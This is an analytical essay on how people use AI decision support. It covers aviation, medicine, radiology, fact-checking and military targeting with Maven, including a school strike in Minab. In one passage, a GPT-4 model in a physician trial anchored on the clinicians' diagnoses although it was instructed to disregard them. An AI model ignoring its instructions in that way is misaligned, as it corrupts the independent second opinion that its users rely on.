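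The pilots' spoken comments as they worked suggest why the combination was quick in the medical emergency. During normal flight, several had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened. Six of the eight pilots with both forms of support used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations. The other six in that group had to check an airport they had not yet considered, which used up the time the recommendation might have saved.

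This preparation was easily undone. Securing the failed engine took several minutes, and the aircraft had moved by then, so the pilots had to reorient themselves. Before Hamburg closed, they had prepared for an urgent landing, which was the wrong problem. The study also tested each pilot alone, whereas an airliner has two, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic.

In a later paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) make a broader case for this kind of help, which they call process-oriented support. The designer finds the hardest part of the operator's own reasoning and helps with that. For the pilots, the hardest part was gathering information, and 30 of the 32 said the tool's greatest benefit was a quick overview. Zhang and Reicherts also report that in their group's other experiments, people relied increasingly on recommendations over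 repeated short sessions, and most heavily on difficult decisions. They say that continuous hints led to less overreliance among the pilots, but the counts above are not enough to establish this.

### Evidence for and against the operator's own options

A tool can also help people assess their own ideas. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed "evaluative AI", in which the user picks a hypothesis and the software supplies evidence for and against it. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. A grid operator considering calling the maintenance crew could ask about that option and see the expected loading ratio and how long the work would take.

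One way to build such a tool is to calculate the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely a fact is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a sensor reading occurs in 80% of cases with a leaking valve and 20% of cases without one, its weight is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 in favour of a leak. A reading equally common in both has a weight of zero. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared such a tool with ordinary recommendations in two experiments. People using the tool made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice, but they also rejected correct advice slightly more often.

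A second test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no significant improvement in decisions, and people engaged little with the evidence they received on both sides.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for effects that overall accuracy could hide. They gave 290 members of the public sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants received no AI help, some received a recommendation in one of three formats, and some explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

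The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true cases from false ones (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they demand before saying yes (the criterion, c). If H is the share of true cases they accept, F is the share of false cases they accept, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

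An analyst who accepts 80% of true matches and 20% of false ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0, because Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.20) is −0.84. If c falls by 0.34 while d′ stays the same, the analyst accepts 88% of true matches and 31% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy falls only from 80% to about 79%, but the analyst now accuses 31 of every 100 innocent people instead of 20.

Compared with no AI, the decision criterion (c) fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, by 0.34 with an added explanation, and by 0.21 when people could also explore alternatives. It fell by 0.09 when the AI gave no recommendation, which could be due to chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no more stable.

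The contrast is less clear than Benk and Miller suggest, because falls of 0.09 and 0.19 aren't far apart when each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. A lower criterion also isn't always a fault, since a security analyst who misses fewer attacks but investigates more false alarms may be doing the job better. But an organisation that tracks only accuracy wouldn't notice that the software had changed which mistakes its staff make. People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

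### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

Several pilots in the diversion study suggested that the tool should hold back its recommendation until they had decided. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport because a first officer who hears it will tend to agree. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for design measures that make people think before they accept advice. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier experiments found that these measures reduced overreliance but were unpleasant to use. The measures also leave people to make part of the decision without help.

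People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles, state their confidence, and then see an AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, a substantial gain but still far below the 76% shown on screen as the AI's past accuracy. The odds that a person would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. Explanations shown afterwards made people more confident but not more accurate.

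The best comparison of the two orders among professionals is a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI*, gave them an hour to work on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to collaborate. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as medical reference sites, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. In both groups, the AI could show where its opinion and the physician's agreed and differed, and critique each diagnosis.

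| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The gap of three percentage points between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten points. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. They were also somewhat faster, averaging 631 seconds per case compared with 688 for the other group, which rose to 723 after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

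The AI in this trial scored higher than unaided physicians, so anchoring on its answers raised their scores on average. The Hanover scenario tested only a case where the recommendation was poor, which would explain why the pilots' experience seems to conflict with these results. The AI's advice was sometimes harmful in the physicians' trial too. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 8%. Which order is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do, as with recommendations in general.

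The trial also found that the AI anchored on the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not. The AI had been instructed to disregard them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined the same problem in eight models from five developers, using published case records, and found that sharing a diagnosis or plan with a model could make its later advice better or worse. A doctor who shares a diagnosis first may therefore not get an independent second opinion.

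This fault is easier to correct in software than in people. The program can analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, store the result, and show it only after the physician has committed to an answer. Neither then anchors on the other, but the physician still has to reach that answer unaided.

Hospitals may not need a strict rule about whether the physician or the AI reasons first. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who reviewed the AI's suggestions after making a diagnosis with others who used the AI while making one. Accuracy improved substantially in both settings.

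### AI that checks a decision already made

Some tools comment on the user's plan instead of offering one of their own. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in an experiment where people chose investment funds to suit a given investor. One assistant recommended funds. The other asked people to describe their plan and reasons, then commented on what they might have overlooked. People built slightly better diversified portfolios, with fewer trades, when they received comments. But writing out the plan was hard work, and the recommendations gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which assistant they preferred. Some found that the comments came too late, because they had already decided what to do.

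The largest test of a checking tool in live work took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o after each main step of a visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice the officer may open, and a red alert requires the officer to read and acknowledge it before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

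Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. An earlier version gave feedback only when officers asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The designers then considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was uncomfortable. A check that runs too early gives feedback on unfinished notes. The designers settled on running it when the officer finishes typing in one field and moves to another.

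The designers also had to limit the alerts. At first, the tool raised red alerts for missing details of a patient's history so often that acting on them all would have changed how the clinics worked. Acknowledging one red alert also made the tool check the next section while it was still half-written, which could trigger another alert. The designers corrected both problems before the main study.

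That study compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer visit with a treatment error in every 14. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as officers learning to avoid the mistakes themselves. The team came from Penda and OpenAI. Reviewers who work from records may also mistake better notes for better care. Patients seen with and without the tool did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better.

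*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether patients at Penda benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. The researchers estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

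The quality of recorded care did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The tool cost about four US cents per patient. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so a check that runs in the background need not take much time. Catching a single problem can matter a great deal even when averages hardly change. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with helping to catch a condition in a child who would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication.

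The officers often failed to act on good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 alerts, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their response justified in only 284. At Hanover, by contrast, most pilots with recommendations accepted a poor one. An operator who has already decided is harder to sway, whether the advice is good or bad.

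## What the human's final decision adds

An operator who makes the final decision can correct the AI's mistakes but can also replace its correct answers with wrong ones. The final decisions are more accurate than the AI's only if the operator corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

Complementarity means that human and AI together do better than either alone. For this to happen, the operator must have information the AI lacks, or at least make different mistakes, because otherwise the operator can't correct the AI's errors. The operator must also recognise when to use that advantage.

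Recognising those cases is often harder than having an advantage in them. Suppose again that an AI is right in 90% of two-answer cases and an operator in 80%, with independent errors. They disagree in 26% of cases: only the AI is right in 18%, and only the operator in 8%. An operator who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would be right in 98% of cases. One who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would be right in 85%, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the operator has to pick the right answer in more than 69% of disagreements (18 / 26).

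### Better than the human or better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

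Those experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI in them is now out of date. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of the results include a measurement of how the AI performed alone.

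| People with AI, compared with | g, 2020 to 2023 (95% confidence interval) | g, generative AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both sets, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, because the higher of two measured scores is partly due to luck. The intervals overlap too much to say that the shortfall has grown, but there is no sign that newer models have removed it.

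These averages combine different situations. In the older set, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People alone correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine. With the AI they reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On bird pictures, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, though they did not test this.

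The kind of task also mattered. When people chose among fixed options, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did somewhat better (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results on creation, the true effect could be zero. Choosing a remedy for an overloaded line is a decision task, and drafting an incident report is a creation task.

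In over 95% of the older systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. In the newer set, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. This is a reason to try it, but the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

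### Trials with newer models

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher than physicians who used it, whether they consulted it before or after making their own assessment. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews this trial and two earlier GPT-4 trials, and reports that physicians using the model did not reliably outperform the model alone in any of them.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured separately how 46 physicians responded to good and bad advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64% of the time. A supporting citation made physicians more likely to accept the model's advice, whether or not it was right. It raised the rate of switching to the correct answer from 34%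 to 77%, but cut the share of wrong advice that physicians resisted from 92% to 35%.

Cohen and colleagues found one arrangement in which people using an AI outscored the AI alone. They gave 80 people law-school admission questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on exactly 60%. The 20 people who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5%. They accepted 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Rejecting correct answers lowered their score by 6.5 percentage points (0.6 × 0.108), while correcting wrong ones raised it by 19 points (0.4 × 0.475), for a net gain of 12.5 points over the model's 60%.

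On visual puzzles, the same calculation puts people who saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations about three percentage points below the AI. They accepted 84.2% of its correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Readers may find it harder to check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern than one of a verbal argument.

The successful case also depended on the AI being wrong unusually often. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would lose 10.3 points by rejecting correct answers and gain only 2.4 by correcting wrong ones. People might reject fewer answers from a better AI, but they would have to reject far fewer to break even. The study had no group that answered the law questions without AI, so it doesn't establish strict complementarity.

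### Radiologists and chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how experts combine an AI's prediction with their own judgement. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They saw each X-ray either alone or with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

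Although the AI was a 2019 model that used only the image, it distinguished patients with a condition from those without it more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' assessments was even more accurate, so the assessments contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to them, but on average they became no more accurate and took slightly longer. Accuracy improved when the AI's prediction was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the prediction was uncertain. Having the clinical history, by contrast, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists'.

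Someone who uses information correctly can't become less accurate on average by receiving more of it, since they can always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for systematic mistakes, using the equation

ln(final odds) = b × ln(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × ln(own odds).

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A person who correctly combines the AI's evidence with their own has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI's evidence adds. In the version that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image.

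### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a plant has a fault, and a pressure sensor then shows a reading that is four times as likely with a fault as without one. The odds of a fault are now 4 to 1, or 80%, and the AI reports 80%. The operator has read the same sensor but treats the AI's report as separate evidence, and so multiplies 4 by 4 to get odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If the rule is to shut the plant down above 90%, the operator will shut it down even though the evidence supports only 80%.

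With the radiologists' weights, the operator would reach 4^0.26 × 4^0.88 = 4.9 to 1, or 83%, which is nearly right. But if the AI had used a second, independent sensor with equally strong evidence, the correct answer would be 94%, and the same weights would still give 83%. Giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from double counting, but it also loses information when the AI's evidence is new.

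Double counting can also move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it, while the AI, using the same image, estimates 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence will raise their own. One who realises that the AI has already accounted for the shadow may instead lower theirs. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the correct adjustment and the double-counted one pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, radiologists were less accurate with the AI.

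Independent agreement, however, can be very valuable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean an 83.1% chance. If both flags always came from the same evidence, the chance would stay at 6.5%.

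Amin and colleagues use a model to work out when a person who double-counts is still worth having. The person and the AI estimate an unknown quantity, and each has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of their errors. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With precisions τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI, the expected squared errors are

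- human alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- human with AI: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The last term is the penalty for overlap. Setting τ₀ and τ_H to 1 gives the following thresholds for the AI's precision.

| Overlap | AI starts to help the human at | AI alone becomes the best choice at |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any precision | 3.1 |
| 45% | Any precision | 1.5 |
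| 67% | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| 85% | Never | 1.0 |

With little overlap, the human's involvement makes results worse only if the AI is much more precise than the human. With 85% overlap, the better of the two should work alone.

These thresholds arise because the human doesn't allow for the overlap. In the same model, a person who did would never do worse with the AI, and the two together would beat the AI alone, however good it became. Training, or a display that lists which readings the AI has used, could raise the point at which the AI should take over. The exact thresholds are illustrative, because nobody has measured the overlap in real jobs. The model also assumes that people give the AI its proper weight, which the radiologists did not.

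### Keeping the human or handing over the decision

The case for letting the AI decide is strongest when it is more accurate than the operator, the operator can't tell which of its answers are wrong, and a later check can establish what was right. The operator's changes then add mostly noise, and each additional mistake harms someone. The operator's time also costs money. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the AI should decide almost all the X-ray cases they analysed if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. Even if that cost were very high, a radiologist should be involved in only about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

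The best argument for keeping the human is that they have information the AI doesn't. The clinical history helped radiologists, and the analysts in the university security centre knew which odd-looking connections were normal on their network. But this advantage can be temporary. The X-ray model lacked the history partly because privacy rules made such records hard to collect for training, and a newer model could use them. The human's advantage lasts longer for things nobody has written down, such as how a caller's voice sounds or what a colleague has just said across the room.

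People often defend human control by pointing to rare cases. Average accuracy is a poor guide to performance in these cases, since a situation that arises once in 1,000 cases can change the average by at most 0.1 percentage points. An operator's general knowledge may help when a case is unlike the AI's training data. But the operator may not have seen a similar case either, so an organisation that relies on this argument should test its operators on unusual cases.

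The experiments above score answers against a known standard, so they don't test value judgments. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. The operator corrects 20 of those errors but introduces 30 new ones, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. If each corrected error would have been a missed attack, and each new one is a false alarm that does a fifth as much harm, the operator has still reduced the total harm. In the case of the overloaded line, there is no known standard for how much a lost safety margin matters, so someone has to judge it. However, managers could set such priorities in advance without an operator deciding every case.

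Another reason to have a person make the final decision is that they can explain it, answer for it and stop a practice that goes wrong. But an operator who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones would take the blame without having much control. An operator kept for this reason needs enough information, time and authority to change the outcome.

### Sending only some cases to a human

An organisation can also use selective handover, in which the software decides some cases and sends the rest to a person. Suppose an AI is confident in 70% of cases and gets 98% of those right. It would get 65% of the remaining cases right, while an operator would get 80% of them right. The AI alone would be right in 88.1% of all cases. If the operator decides the uncertain cases, the total rises to 92.6% (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.80).

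Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested ways of dividing an online fact-checking task between people and AI. They first measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's confidence, used the results to calculate the best arrangement, and then tested five arrangements in a second experiment. When the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment were less accurate than the assessment alone, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best arrangement automated those cases and gave people the uncertain ones together with the AI's assessment. Hiding the assessment in the uncertain cases worked about as well, so most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and AI.

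The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o. When the researchers recalculated the best arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, the new arrangement still sent some cases to people, but far fewer, and was barely more accurate than full automation. The arithmetic above shows why. If the AI is confident in 95% of cases and right in 75% of the rest, an operator who is right in 80% of those adds only a quarter of a percentage point to overall accuracy. The participants were members of the public, however, and an operator with local knowledge might add more.

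Software can also choose which cases to show AI advice for. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes showing advice only when it is expected to reduce the person's errors by more than a set threshold. On benchmark data, this worked better than always showing the advice or never showing it. Results with real users varied by task, possibly because people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

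Under selective handover, the AI decides the cases it keeps, so it is no longer decision support for them. This arrangement depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, because a confident mistake never reaches the operator, and an attacker may try to cause one. Sending operators a random sample of the confident cases would help to reveal such mistakes and give operators some practice with ordinary cases, which they would otherwise stop seeing.

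### Measuring the human contribution

The rate at which operators reject recommendations is a poor measure of their contribution. An operator who rejects none may be checking an excellent AI carefully or approving everything unread, and frequent rejections may replace good answers with bad ones. An evaluation needs to compare the human alone, the AI alone and the two together on similar cases, with someone other than the operator establishing the right answers. It should count the errors operators correct separately from those they introduce, and measure the harm prevented and caused. Recording the operator's own answer before showing the AI's makes this easier, though answering first can affect the operator's final decision.

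These numbers can change as people get used to an AI. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They define four effects, which the table illustrates with invented numbers for operators after six months. In this example, operators who never had the AI are right in 85% of cases.

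| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use today (92%) against never (85%) | +7 points |
| Habituation | Use throughout (88%) against first use today (92%) | −4 points |
| Global | Use throughout (88%) against never (85%) | +3 points |
| Skilling | Use until today, then none (81%) against never (85%) | −4 points |

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. In this example, a one-day trial would give an estimate more than twice the lasting benefit, and even a six-month trial would not detect the loss of skill unless researchers took the AI away from some operators.

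Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning operators to groups that always have the AI, never have it, or gain or lose it at different times. Many trials instead randomise individual cases, as the Copenhagen emergency service did with its calls. If using the AI changes how people work without it, these trials are open to the same bias as the colonoscopy trials. Wang and Baiocchi's design avoids this bias but gives less precise estimates for the same number of operators. It also assumes the software stays the same throughout the trial, which is hard to arrange when developers replace their models every few months.

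## When there is too little time to check

Someone who checks an AI's answers needs time to do it, and AI can take that time away simply by doing its own work faster. It may find more cases that need a decision, or propose more options for each case, while the people who check them read and think no faster than before. On average they have

review time per case = (reviewers × hours available) / cases.

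Ten analysts working eight hours each can spend 12 minutes on each of 400 cases. If AI raises the number of cases to 4,000, they have 72 seconds for each, and keeping the 12 minutes would take 100 analysts. The actual time per case is shorter, because people also take breaks and have other work. Cases also rarely arrive evenly. Five analysts who get 60 alerts in a normal hour can spend five minutes on each, but only one minute if 300 arrive in the first hour of an attack, when a mistake may matter most.

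Having less time per case does no harm if AI shortens the check by as much, for example by fetching the evidence, as the assistant in the university security centre did. Operators run short of time when the number of cases grows faster than the checks get shorter. If a team has just enough time to check every case properly, and AI then multiplies the cases by ten but only halves the time a proper check takes, the team can check only one case in five.

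Giving an operator more options for one problem is less dangerous than giving them more problems to decide on. If the system lists 300 ways to relieve an overloaded line, the operator has to check only the one they pick, though they may miss a better one they never read. But when they have to approve action on 300 separate lines, they must check all of them, because any faulty action they miss will go ahead.

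### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI support for battle managers in a series of short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that chose the best available weapon for a target someone had already identified. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people.

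Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, reading all 6,000 would take almost 17 hours. A crew with one hour would have three minutes per problem, enough to read 18 of the 300 solutions, and in practice the software's ranking would determine which 18 they read.

This could still work well, because the crew needs only one good solution per problem. The Department of War mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and would have been valid more than 90% of the time with one adjustment. If 70% of solutions are valid and the errors are independent, a set of three will include at least one valid solution 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³ = 0.973). But solutions from the same program are likely to share their errors. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise,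 Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the experiment, gives the example of software that proposes an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A program that ignores cloud can make the same mistake in all 300 solutions, and ten seconds is hardly enough time for the crew to notice the omission.

The two accounts differ on how many options the machines added. The Department of War says the machines produced 30 times as many as human-only teams, while Claude recalled the machines producing ten options in about eight seconds and the human teams three in 16 minutes. They may have counted different things. An Air Force research unit also collected data on operators' performance and workload, but the official account gives no workload figures. It also omits the most important figure here, how often crews caught an invalid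 solution.

In the third experiment, human participants and AI systems wrote whole plans, such as how to carry out an airstrike or protect a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human participants' plans. The systems produced plans in under a minute, while the participants typically took around 19 minutes. If those percentages held in combat, a hurried crew would do better to accept the best system's plan unread than to write its own.

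There are several reasons to doubt that these results would hold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the scenario deliberately took operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. They had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to remember, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The AI systems received the same material, but the company behind the best one had first cleaned the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance. In a real operation, someone would have to do that work before the AI could start. The organisers also simulated weather by hand, so the experiment was a weak test of the kind of error Claude had described.

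The 97% is the best system's score, while the 48% is for the operators as a group. The published accounts don't give the other systems' scores or show how well crews did using the best system's plans. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output. He also told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that making such plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

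### Maven in the war with Iran

A battle manager can ignore most of the plans on a screen, but forces may act on every target on a list. The US military's main software for targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to help analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action. Maven therefore supported information acquisition, information analysis and action selection.

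In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, and that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. Reviewers who had 30 minutes for each target at the old rate would have six minutes at the new one, unless their number also grew.

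In *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to Congress, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven and a companion data system with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Stanley describes the gain in speed as "from days into seconds" in one passage, and in another says that the time to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. The second figure is easier to believe for a process that includes human decisions. The statement doesn't include the number of wrong targets or the time people spent checking targets.

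An article in War on the Rocks estimates the checking time by dividing 24 hours by the 1,000 strikes widely reported for the first day, which gives about 86 seconds per decision. But this would be the review time only if one decision-maker handled the targets one after another, starting when the war did. Fifty reviewers working around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners can prepare targets before a war begins. The estimate shows how often a decision had to be completed, but the time spent on each depends on the number of reviewers, which these accounts don't give.

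Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. The software gave little indication of why it had chosen them. This is one person's experience, and the targets may all have been valid. But by this account the targeter lacked the information to check them, and more time alone would not have fixed that.

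There is little evidence on whether AI targeting makes strikes safer for civilians. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites an early test in which Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, but this is weak evidence about the version in use in 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) reports 64 strikes attributed to US forces and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The US also loosened its targeting rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes in that period, so the rise can't be attributed to Maven.

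### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, as Just Security notes. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk missile, a weapon Iran doesn't have. In September 2026, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not released its own report by late November and said the investigation was continuing.

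AI's role is much less certain. The main account comes from unnamed officials who described the unreleased investigation to Bloomberg. Many other outlets repeat it, but this doesn't make it better confirmed. They said the site had once been part of a military compound and that targeting records still listed it as one. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their claim that some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds, from the same account, that Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site.

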